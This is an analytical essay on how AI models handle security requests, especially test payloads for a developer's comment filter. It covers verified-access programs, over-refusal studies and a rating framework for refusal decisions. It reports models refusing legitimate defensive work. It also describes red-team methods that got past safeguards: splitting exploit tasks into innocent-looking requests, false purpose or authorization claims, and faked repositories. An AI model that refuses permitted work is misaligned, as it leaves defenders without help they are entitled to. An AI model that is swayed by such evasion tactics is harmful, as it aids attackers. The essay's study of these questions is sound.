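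To get Defense Access, an individual needs a paid plan, government-issued photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must supply their registration details and state that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, organizations will need phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys.

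Red Team Access also requires staff to pass background checks and use company accounts on devices that the organization controls. An in-house team must also document its organization's security program and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access.

Approval normally covers an organization's work on its own code and products. A company that sells a detector can use its approval to write fixtures for that detector. A consultant who writes the same fixtures for a client's product needs a second approval, which takes about another week.

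### What other companies publish

OpenAI has a program of the same type, Trusted Access for Cyber. The application security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) lists it with a second OpenAI announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 14, 2026), and a TechCrunch article from later that month about OpenAI restricting access to a product called Cyber. According to the article's headline, OpenAI had recently criticized Anthropic for limiting Mythos. At both companies, a user's identity helps determine what the model will do.

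Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy is more general. The December 2024 version bars people from generating content that facilitates malware, phishing or attacks on other people's services. It allows exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A test suite could plausibly qualify, but the policy has no graded list like Anthropic's that would let a developer check.

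GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, lets users choose among models from several companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that Fable 5 became available to power Copilot's agents soon after its release. A developer who selects it there would presumably face Anthropic's safeguards, and could get a different response to the same request by switching to another company's model. Anthropic offers its two lower tiers through outside platforms, but developers have to ask their platform whether it takes part.

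### Complaints about blocks and checks

The most common complaint is that the classifiers react to security vocabulary. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK found that terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (the catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities), frequently sent Fable 5 requests to the fallback model, considerably more often than Anthropic's published false-alarm rate would suggest. Professionals who imitate attackers have a related complaint. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes running into the new restrictions in April 2026 while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and argues that agents greatly speed up legitimate work of this kind.

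Anthropic doesn't dispute that it blocks legitimate users. It argues that the same abilities help both attackers and defenders, and that it can widen access gradually. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company first gave its strongest models to a small group of organizations that secure critical software, which gave them time to repair vulnerabilities before attackers could get models of similar ability. This argument is convincing for a model that discovers unknown flaws in web browsers. It has little bearing on requests for well-known scripts, which the classifier blocks only because it can't reliably distinguish them from more dangerous requests.

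Verification also draws complaints, and the identity checks are its most personal part. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to process documents and selfies. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* notes that Persona's backers include Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, which has also invested in Anthropic. Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped it after users objected. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic looks at the records only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and that Persona's contract limits how it may use them. These protections are reasonable, but a volunteer who maintains a free sanitizer may still be unwilling to send a passport photo to a third party to get test data.

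Another objection concerns data retention. A detector's test suite can be sensitive because it shows which attacks the product is meant to detect and, by omission, which it isn't. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. The verification program also requires data retention, which LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. Anthropic says in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that it needs the data to monitor for misuse and detect bad actors. Some organizations are exempt, and the company plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control.

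In July, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, and in early October within seven. It now aims for two days for Defense Access, and attributes the longer waits for Red Team Access to high demand. A security team that will use its access for months can tolerate a two-day wait, but for a web developer whose agent has stopped halfway through a test file, it makes far more sense to copy the payloads from a public collection. Verification therefore does little for most developers, who need attack strings only occasionally.

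Anthropic acknowledged in July that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. In its current guide, it repeats the warning about blocked work and advises affected users to check that an administrator has switched on their access, since approval alone doesn't do this on most business products. Some organizations may never qualify. Anthropic is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers because they might pass the capabilities on.

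### Older rules for the same problem

People were arguing about dual-use security tools long before language models could write them. In March 2021 GitHub, the largest host of public code, removed a working exploit for Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. In June 2021 GitHub adopted a policy that explicitly allows exploits and malware samples for research, and GitHub presumes that the people who post them mean well. The policy forbids using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for instance to deliver malware to victims or control infected machines. If attackers widely abuse a dual-use project during an ongoing campaign, GitHub may restrict access to it.

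GitHub's policy targets active harm, so it allows a repository full of attack fixtures, even one containing the hostile macros that Anthropic's classifiers block. GitHub can be more permissive because it hosts material that somebody else has already made, and because it can wait for evidence of abuse and then remove the material, whereas an assistant can't take back a payload after providing it.

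Criminal law puts more weight on intent. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires countries to criminalize making or distributing a program whose main purpose is to commit computer offenses, but only if the person acts without right and intends somebody to use it for such an offense. The article expressly excludes tools for the authorized testing or protection of a computer system. Both the intent requirement and the testing exclusion protect the developer with the comment form, because she has no criminal intent and is testing her own site. Anthropic's prohibited category has no equivalent exception for people using Fable.

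The United Kingdom's version is stricter in one respect. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it an offense to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending that someone use it in a computer crime. An article can be any program or electronic data, so a text file of payloads would count. The section also covers anyone who supplies an article "believing that it is likely to be used" in such a crime, even if they don't want it to be. It contains no express exception for testing, which worried security researchers who publish their tools. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales states that a legitimate security industry produces such articles, and directs prosecutors to consider whether an article is widely available and has a substantial lawful use.

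The offense of supplying is the closest of these rules to an assistant's situation, since a supplier often has to guess what a stranger will do. The guidance clearly favors treating the supply of a textbook script as innocent, because the script is widely available and developers use it for tests every day. The legal threshold is also much higher than Anthropic's. A supplier without criminal intent breaks the law only if they believe misuse is likely, whereas Anthropic's safety margin is meant to block requests even when misuse is unlikely.

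## How can a test payload be told apart from an attack?

A payload's text doesn't show whether it will end up in a test file or in a stranger's comment form, but the request for it usually contains more evidence. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose rating each security request on five dimensions and using the ratings to decide whether to help. They developed the method at Irregular, an AI security company, with partial funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The method separates most requests for fixtures from attacks fairly well. It works poorly on payloads written to get past the developer's own filter, and it can't show whether the developer owns the website she wants to test.

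### Five ratings

| Dimension | What the raters estimate | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the assistant would carry out if it complied fully | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the person meant to attack | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
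| Technical Complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | Non-expert, apprentice (1–3 years' experience), practitioner (3–10), expert (10 or more) |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the person or their organization | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often legitimate users make similar requests | Extremely rare or never, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

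Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a shorter summary of the method, reduces every dimension to low, moderate or high.

Linder and colleagues illustrate contribution by expanding a request in steps. Checking private Python code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing an exploit for any that are found contributes meaningfully. If the assistant also finds exposed targets and runs the exploit against them, it has automated nearly the whole attack. Raters consider how much work the attacker still has to do, not just how many steps remain. When an answer could serve several kinds of attack, they rate its contribution to the kind it would help most.

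In principle, the danger of an answer is how much it raises an attacker's chance of success, weighted by the harm that success would do. Linder and colleagues estimate this increase from contribution and complexity together, since an answer adds little if the attacker could have found it with a search engine. They estimate the value to defenders from how much one answer helps and how often people ask. They judge danger one answer at a time because a small fraction of attacks does most of the harm, whereas defensive value adds up over many ordinary users. Complexity increases both danger and defensive value, because an expert-level answer gives a novice attacker or defender something they couldn't have produced alone.

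Older classifications of attacks can't capture these distinctions. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical requests for a guide to making software start automatically, one for a Windows computer and one for a Cisco network device. Both fall into the same category in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. Irregular's experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common among legitimate users. Plenty of ordinary Windows programs start this way, and antivirus software often catches abuse of the method.

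### From ratings to a decision

A decision tree turns the ratings into a policy by checking one or more of them at each step. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies uses only risk and benefit. It allows a request if the risk is low and the benefit is at least moderate, although in one worked example it refuses a request with those ratings. Linder and colleagues say this policy would certainly be too restrictive. It refuses a request to review a company's domain name settings and suggest safer ones, because the experts rated the risk as medium, even though they thought the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Taken literally, it would also refuse a request to convert a folder of photos to another format, because its defensive benefit is rated negligible in the paper. The policy only makes sense for requests already identified as security work by other means.

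The other two policies use all five dimensions, and the paper doesn't recommend any of the three. In its examples, a single rating can change the decision. Suppose a request would make a meaningful contribution at apprentice level, with medium risk and significant benefit. The middle policy allows it if such requests are quite common among legitimate users and refuses it if they are quite uncommon. Yet Linder and colleagues describe frequency ratings as highly subjective, because experts answer from their own careers, and think the ratings should probably come from data on real requests.

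Experts developed the dimensions by writing harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rating them while ignoring any stated purpose. They then searched for pairs of requests with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. They revised the dimensions after finding each pair, until they could find no more obvious cases. The paper presents the result as organized expert judgment, not measurement. The experts disagreed, for example, about whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes an apprentice or a practitioner. They also rated everything by hand, so a company using the method at scale would have to train a classifier on ratings like these.

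Some of the published ratings are questionable, including one for something close to fixture work. A company evaluating a cloud security product asks for a script that finds common misconfigurations, so that it can check whether the product detects them. In one example, a hypothetical policy forbids this script but allows help setting up an intrusion detector that ignores a particular range of addresses. The experts thought the detector request would contribute almost nothing to an attack, although an intruder could use such an exemption to avoid detection. They rated a similar request elsewhere in the paper higher for both contribution and risk. In a second example, another hypothetical policy allows the cloud script. Linder and colleagues only want to show that each dimension could change a decision, but their examples also show that a policy can be no better than its ratings.

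### Six requests for one filter

The developer with the comment form might ask for six kinds of test input. The ratings below are illustrative and don't come from Irregular.

| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments that resemble attacks | None | Negligible | Non-expert | Moderate | Quite common |
| Standard strings from public collections | Minimal | Low | Apprentice | Moderate | Quite common |
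| Inert variations on a known kind of attack | Minimal | Low | Practitioner | Moderate | Quite common |
| An input that gets through her own filter | Meaningful | Low | Practitioner | Moderate | Occasional |
| An input that gets through a named commercial product | Meaningful | Medium | Expert | Negligible | Quite uncommon |
| An input aimed at a live website | Full or near-full | Medium | Practitioner | Moderate | Occasional |

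Standard strings rate one category higher than look-alikes on contribution, risk and complexity, because a standard string can work against a site with no filter. The inert variations rate higher than standard strings only on complexity. "Inert" means that the script does nothing except show that it ran, which protects the developer's own machines if a test goes wrong but hardly limits misuse, since an attacker could substitute a harmful action. The variations test her filter much better than a single string does, but the benefit rating stays the same because "moderate" covers both a single vulnerability and a small class of related attacks.

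An input that gets through the developer's own filter would contribute meaningfully to an attack on her comment form, since finding one is the main technical work. Legitimate requests for such inputs are also somewhat less common. If the target is a named commercial product, every rating except contribution gets worse. The risk extends to all of the product's customers, the work is harder, and the developer gains almost nothing because she can't fix the product. The vendor's own engineers would benefit far more, but they could show the assistant the product's source code.

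If an agent both writes the input and sends it to the live website, the agent's contribution falls in the top category. Benefit and frequency rise again, because owners test their live sites.

A simple policy for these requests could have four steps:

1. Refuse if the risk is high or worse.
2. Otherwise, help if the contribution is minimal or none.
3. Refuse if the contribution is full or near-full.
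4. In the remaining cases, help only if the benefit is at least moderate and legitimate users ask at least occasionally.

Under this policy, the assistant provides the look-alikes, the standard strings and the inert variations at step 2, and refuses the request involving the live website at step 3. At step 4, it refuses the request involving the commercial product but provides the input that gets through her own filter. If step 4 required a significant benefit, only the decision about her own filter would change.

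The decision about the live website is less certain than it looks. Irregular's experts rated a comparable request for a tool that tests a company's API gateway (the entry point for requests from other programs) from the internet, using only the gateway's address. They rated its defensive benefit as high and called such requests quite common. That assessment is reasonable if the company owns the gateway but badly wrong otherwise, and none of the five ratings records who owns the target.

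Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that their ratings can fail to distinguish writing code for someone from running it for them, and they suggest a separate rating for this. That rating would help with fixtures, because a test that runs against a local copy of a page never contacts anyone else's computer.

### An input that gets through her own filter

If the filter stops every string in a public collection, the developer learns that it handles published attacks. She learns more from an input that gets through, because it reveals a hole she can repair.

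Anthropic similarly warns that, in testing its own models for prompt injection, fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Gray Swan, a security testing company, trained two automated attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports that the older attacker succeeded in about 3% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 with the model's extra injection safeguards switched off. The newer one, which had longer and more varied training, succeeded in 91%. Anthropic considers the newer attacker harsher than anything it expects in practice, but a team that had only the older one would have thought the model far safer than it was.

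This kind of request is also the closest of the six to evasion, which Anthropic prohibits. Both the developer and an attacker want someone to find what a defense misses. But once the developer repairs her filter, the input no longer works against her site and becomes a regression test. An input that gets through a commercial product keeps working against its customers until the vendor issues a repair and they install it.

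Irregular's examples describe checking private code for injection flaws and proposing repairs as quite common among defenders, and they treat writing an exploit for a flaw as a meaningful contribution to an attack. An input that gets through the filter falls between these examples. It demonstrates the flaw but, if it is inert, does nothing with it, so careful raters could disagree about whether the contribution is minimal or meaningful. Under the four-step policy, a minimal rating would decide the request at step 2.

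Anthropic's published test results suggest that its policy allows such inputs. In another test, Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 24 scenarios, each with a single file of vulnerable code. When the attacker prompted it, Fable 5.1 found the vulnerabilities and sometimes also wrote inputs that triggered them. Anthropic didn't count either as a failure, because its current policy permits both. None of the scenarios led to a working exploit. The developer's request, where the assistant has the filter's source code open, looks very similar to these scenarios.

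However, many developers don't write their own sanitizers. If her filter mostly passes comments to a popular free library, an input that gets past the library may also work on thousands of other sites. The request then resembles the one about the commercial product, even though she describes it as a test of her own code. This raises the risk but also the possible benefit, since she could report the flaw to the library's maintainers, who could fix it for everyone.

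An assistant can often tell from the code whether a weakness is in the developer's own work or in a library she uses. If it is in her own code, an inert input that demonstrates it is very useful to her but of little use to strangers. If it is in the library, the maintainers should probably hear about it before it goes into a public test suite.

### Stated purpose and technical content

Linder and colleagues ignore stated purposes because anyone can make one up. They asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to contain passwords, download them and erase the recent access logs. All three models refused when the request began with a malicious purpose and complied when it didn't. Attackers can therefore get past a safeguard that relies on stated purposes by hiding theirs.

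In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, studied requests from students defending networks in a competition. They argue that models refuse such requests because they resemble attacks. Someone who asks how a piece of malware stays on a computer, for example, may want to remove it or to write something like it, and would use the same words either way. They say models should instead reason about intent and authorization, and point out that authorization is explicit and on record in professional security work.

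In their data, models refused more often when a request mentioned authorization. They suggest that the mention may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Campbell and colleagues object to judging a request by its resemblance to an attack, and Irregular doesn't rate requests that way. A question about how malware stays on a computer, for example, would probably get a low rating for contribution and a good one for benefit, and most policies based on the ratings would allow an answer.

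Of the six requests, an assistant can judge the look-alikes, the standard strings and the inert variations by their technical content alone, so the developer shouldn't have to explain who she is. Intent and authorization matter most for the live website, where the same input could be part of a routine security check or a crime. But anyone can write "I have permission to test this", so the sentence doesn't prove that she is authorized to test the website, and she doesn't need it to get the standard strings.

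Anthropic treats believing such a sentence as a fault. A second model looked for this and many other faults in about 4,100 simulated sessions with Mythos 5.1, which showed this one about as much as Mythos 5 did. In separate conversations about harmful requests, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and that a respectable framing swayed it somewhat more easily than it swayed Mythos 5.

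A model can therefore fail Campbell and colleagues' standard by disregarding genuine permission, and Anthropic's by believing a false claim. The honest request and the false one may be worded identically, so telling them apart requires something outside the conversation, such as the verified access that AI companies now offer. Campbell and colleagues partly accept this. They write that users don't state their intent plainly, and suggest that models infer it from a longer stretch of conversation.

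Ignoring purpose altogether goes too far, though. An admission of malice is much better evidence than a claim of innocence, because attackers have every reason to claim a good purpose and hardly anyone has a reason to invent a bad one. The three models in Linder and colleagues' experiment were right to refuse the request with the malicious opening, and a policy based only on content would ignore that evidence. Their compliance with the other version is more worrying, because it still asked them to collect passwords and erase the logs.

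### What a repository adds

A coding agent usually sees much more than the request. In the developer's repository, it can find the filter, a test harness (the code that runs the tests and reports the results) and an inert target, in this case a copy of the comment page that runs only on her own machine. All of this fits her account of what she is doing.

How much it proves depends on how much more often defenders have such a project than attackers do. Suppose that one in every 100 people who request payloads intends harm, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 80% of the defenders and 20% of the attackers ask from inside a project with a filter and tests. Seeing such a project then changes the odds to

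(1 × 0.2) : (99 × 0.8) = 1 : 396

and the chance that the person is an attacker falls from 1% to about 0.25%. If attackers learn that a project gets them better answers and 80% of them set one up, the odds go back to 1 to 99 and the project tells the assistant nothing. These numbers are invented, but any evidence that is easy to fake loses its value in this way once people know that it counts.

A coding agent can fake a project in minutes by writing a small filter with a test suite. A long history of changes by several people is harder to fake, but anyone can copy a public project along with its history. Anthropic's rule about vulnerability searches, which allows them in source code but not in binaries, has the same weakness. Having the source is good evidence when the code is private, but anyone can get the source of open-source software.

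A standing instruction to an agent is no better as evidence. Campbell and colleagues expect that companies will tell their defensive agents in advance that they are authorized to analyze threats, but an attacker could make the same claim to an agent just as easily.

The repository is more useful for limiting what the assistant writes. A test for the developer's filter calls her function, uses her comment format and checks for the output her page needs. If someone invented the project to trick the assistant, they get an input that defeats a filter they wrote themselves, which is of very little use unless that filter is a copy of one that real sites use. So what the code under test does and where it came from matter more than whether the repository looks genuine.

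The work can also fail to match the stated purpose, as when someone asks for fixtures in a project with nothing to test, or for a "test" that contacts an outside address. These signs are more informative than a tidy test folder because an honest developer would rarely produce them. They aren't conclusive either, since some people write tests before the code, and some tests legitimately use a company's own staging server (a private copy of its site).

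### Payloads that work outside the test file

Calling a payload a test fixture doesn't change what it can do. Anthropic describes a similar case from its election testing of Mythos 5.1, a request for a scene in a novel in which a phone caller deceives people about polling locations. The model worked on the scene but declined to include a script for the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story.

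The same reasoning applies to an input that gets through a named commercial product. Anyone could copy the input out of the test file and use it against the product's customers, whatever the file is called. The argument is convincing here and leads to the same decision as the ratings.

As a general rule, however, it would exclude almost every working fixture, since even the textbook SQL string works outside a test file. The novel loses little without a usable script, because readers can follow a scene in which the narrator summarizes the call. But a test without the payload doesn't test anything, as with the placeholder that passes through a broken comment filter unchanged.

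The argument also assumes that the text would be useful to someone else. A new phone script would save a fraudster some work, but an attacker can already copy strings from a public collection, and an input fitted to the developer's own filter may fail everywhere else. So the argument is strong when a payload would work against other people's systems and isn't already available, as with the commercial product or a flaw in a popular library. It is weak for the standard strings and for most inputs that exploit a mistake in the developer's own code.

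An assistant that refuses to write a harmful text can still help someone produce it. In another election test, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining but described how someone could put such a list together. Anthropic notes that this description could make the task easier. Similarly, an assistant that declines to write an input for the commercial product, but explains in detail which weakness the input would exploit, has revealed most of what it meant to withhold.

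### Requests that come in pieces

Irregular's ratings apply to one request at a time, so they can miss a harmful task that someone has divided into innocent-looking parts. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign run largely through an AI model, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They argue that individual requests in such a campaign can have low ratings for contribution even when together they supply the decisive parts of an attack. For this reason, they call their own method necessary but not sufficient.

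As part of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, an outside testing company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible failures, and in 10 of them the testers had divided the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, including requests for repairs and the tests to verify them. Six of those 10 produced no working exploit. The other four produced one only with the help of a second, less capable model, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as much without Fable 5.1.

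These results suggest that splitting up a task gained the testers little, at least for flaws that were already public. They also show that some of the parts can be requests for security tests, so an assistant can't assume that anything called a verification test is harmless.

Splitting the work into several requests isn't suspicious in itself, because people normally write software that way. The developer will probably ask for a few standard strings, then some variations, then a repair and a test to confirm it. The direction of the requests is more revealing. If a session moves from her own filter to a named product and then to somebody's live website, the assistant has reason to reconsider the earlier requests, although it can't take back what it has already written.

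Linder and colleagues therefore recommend combining request-level ratings with checks on a user's history and limits on what agents can do. Campbell and colleagues similarly propose considering more of the conversation, though the two groups disagree about how much weight to give a stated purpose. Looking at more of the session can also help legitimate users, because a request for an input that gets past a filter is much less alarming when the user has just spent an hour working on that filter.

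## How often are defenders refused?

Published refusal rates for legitimate security requests range from zero to nearly 100%. The rates differ mostly because of what the testers asked and whether safety classifiers were running. None of the tests separates requests for test fixtures from other security work, so they are only indirect evidence of how often the developer with the comment form would be refused.

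### How over-refusal tests work

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer, and counting how many it declines. Many safety benchmarks don't measure this. HarmBench, for example, measures only whether models help with dangerous tasks. Campbell and colleagues list two general benchmarks that do include harmless requests. OR-Bench (2024) measures only over-refusal, while FORTRESS (2025) also measures how often jailbreaks succeed.

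Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024) measures the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless security requests that a model refuses because it misclassifies them as harmful. It found that many models could help with borderline but harmless requests and still reject most unsafe ones. The test requests were synthetic, though, and people doing security work may ask for different things in different words.

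### Requests from a defense competition

Campbell and colleagues used requests from real defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. The study covers three models from 2024 and 2,390 exchanges, each with one prompt and one answer. The organizers had approved the competition, so the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake.

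They counted an answer as a refusal if it declined outright, declined with an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional, or gave only generic advice. The models refused 291 requests by this count:

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
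| With claimed authorization | 21.8% |
| Without claimed authorization | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and claimed authorization | 50.0% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

The attack vocabulary has eleven terms, including "exploit", "bypass" and "payload", so a developer who asks for "a payload for my test" would fall into the group with the 30.5% refusal rate.

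System hardening has the highest refusal rate of any task, at 43.8%, which is surprising because hardening means tightening a system's settings and needn't involve an attack. The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so this rate could reflect as few as 7 refusals in 16 requests. Knowing only the task barely helped to predict which requests the models refused, which suggests that the tasks with the highest rates made up a small part of the data.

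In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI's website, Campbell (2026) adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but he gives no figure for this. He also describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, with unusable answers in addition, whereas the paper includes both in that number.

The study doesn't show whether refusals hurt anyone's defense. Campbell and colleagues mention comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result.

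### Why attack words predict so little

The researchers also tried to predict refusals from the prompts. One predictor used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Another used only the presence of attack vocabulary and authorization claims. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The predictor using embeddings scored 0.827, and the one using vocabulary and authorization claims scored 0.572.

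The keywords did badly mainly because they are rare. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained attack vocabulary, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, nearly 90% of the total, were of prompts containing none of the eleven terms. For a signal that is either present or absent,

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of refused prompts with the signal − share of answered prompts with the signal)

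About 12% of the refused prompts and 4% of the answered ones contained attack vocabulary, so using it to predict refusal gives an AUC of 0.54. Authorization claims were about as rare, so adding them could only raise the AUC a little.

Prompts containing an attack term were much more likely to be refused, but a model that simply reacted to those terms would have produced a very different pattern of refusals. These numbers therefore don't support Campbell and colleagues' claim that attack vocabulary is "the dominant predictor of refusal".

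The paper's more careful explanation is that models learn to refuse many prompts that are close in meaning to harmful content. On average, models had refused 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one. This explanation is plausible, but embeddings also capture whether a prompt asks for something that a model has good reason to refuse. Duplicates may also have inflated both results. The paper implies that all three models received the same prompts. If they did, a predictor could have been trained on one model's response to a prompt and tested on another model's response to the same prompt.

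### How the study counted refusals

A program searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help", and counted the answer as a refusal if it found any of them. One pattern matches the words "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. Helpful answers are most likely to be miscounted this way when they are about malware and attacks, which may account for part of the high refusal rates there. The program could also miss answers that were too vague to use but contained none of the phrases.

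To check the program, three of the researchers labeled 200 answers by hand. The program counted 50% of them as refusals and the people 35%, and the two agreed on 80%. Those three figures are enough to reconstruct the full result:

| | People: refusal | People: answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: refusal | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Program: answer | 5 | 95 | 100 |

More than a third of the refusals that the program counted were false alarms. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds.

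That conclusion depends on how the researchers chose the 200 answers. They describe the sample as random, but the program flagged half of it as refusals and only 12.2% of the whole dataset. A random sample would have contained about 24 flagged answers instead of 100. Perhaps the researchers took 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers. In that case, about 65% of the 291 flagged answers in the dataset were real refusals (189), as were about 5% of the 2,099 unflagged answers (105). The total would be 294 refusals, or 12.3% of the dataset.

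So the overall rate may be about right, but only because the two kinds of error cancel out. It isn't an upper bound, and it is imprecise because the 5% miss rate comes from just five answers. The corrected rate would be about 10% if the program had missed 2%, and about 17% if it had missed 10%. The rates for attack vocabulary and for individual tasks are harder to correct, since the program's errors may be more common in some groups than in others.

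### What the comparisons can show

A keyword search sorted the prompts into those with attack vocabulary and those without. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they contain different prompts, and a student who writes "exploit" is probably asking for something riskier on average. Some students asked for attack tools. In the paper's one full example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, in order to train competitors, and Llama refused. The student's purpose was honest, but refusing such requests could be a sensible policy, so counting the refusal as a mistake is questionable.

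The comparison for authorization has the same problem. The search terms for authorization claims included "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized", but also "our network", "pentest" and "CTF" (capture the flag, a contest that often involves breaking into practice systems). People who mention penetration tests or these contests are more likely to want help with an attack. The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and claimed authorization seems to be based on only about ten prompts.

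One experiment tested the effect of authorization claims more directly. A model rewrote prompts to remove the claims while keeping the technical request and any attack vocabulary, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the claims cause some refusals. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because the paper describes rewording only the refused prompts and doesn't report resending them unchanged. A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so the rate might have fallen somewhat even without the rewording.

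This experiment can't show whether attack vocabulary affects refusals, because the instructions for rewriting the prompts were to keep that vocabulary. The paper's appendix nevertheless presents the experiment as proof that keywords cause refusals. The study gives good evidence that models from 2024 refused a noticeable share of legitimate security requests, but much weaker evidence about why.

### Newer models without their classifiers

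Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests through the API, where it had no system prompt, and 0.34% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where it had one. The highest rate among the recent Claude models in the comparison was 1.54%, for Sonnet 5 on claude.ai.

These requests were about sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer. They covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and Anthropic publishes one average refusal rate for all of them, so a higher rate for cybersecurity might not be visible. Each test was also a single request, whereas a coding agent may work through dozens of steps.

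Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results measure how willing the model is to help, not how often the probe and the classifier would block the developer's request.

### Newer models with classifiers running

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Most people don't use the model for security work, so this average is a poor measure of how often the safeguards trigger for those who do. If 3 in every 100 sessions involved security and the safeguards triggered in all of them, they would add only three percentage points to the overall rate.

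Vals AI, an outside company that evaluates models, reports in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it had to run Fable 5 with a fallback model because of "a high rate of refusals", especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of those questions. The article doesn't give the number of questions or separate the two subjects.

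Other testers gave the model programming tasks. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) describes a test by the security company Endor Labs in which the model repaired vulnerable code. For *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on a web application built with the Ruby on Rails framework. Vals AI later repeated its own tests with the newer model and describes them in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

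| Tester | Model | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* | Fable 5 | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Refused nearly all |
| Compagna | Fable 5 | 200 repairs of vulnerable code | Refused none |
| Kryukov and Petrov | Fable 5 | One task phrased like a penetration test report | Failed all three attempts |
| Kryukov and Petrov | Fable 5.1 | The same task | Fixed every reported flaw |
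| Vals AI | Fable 5.1 | 262 tasks from SRE Bench | Used a fallback model on 195 (74%) |
| Vals AI | Fable 5.1 | 267 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Used a fallback model on 23 (9%) |

The first two teams both tested Fable 5 in June 2026 with its classifiers on, so their results probably differ because they gave it different tasks. Repairing known vulnerabilities is on Anthropic's list of benign activities. Compagna also mentions that the benchmark hid parts of the code for the model to rebuild, so at least some of the tasks would have looked like ordinary programming, unlike a direct question about cybersecurity.

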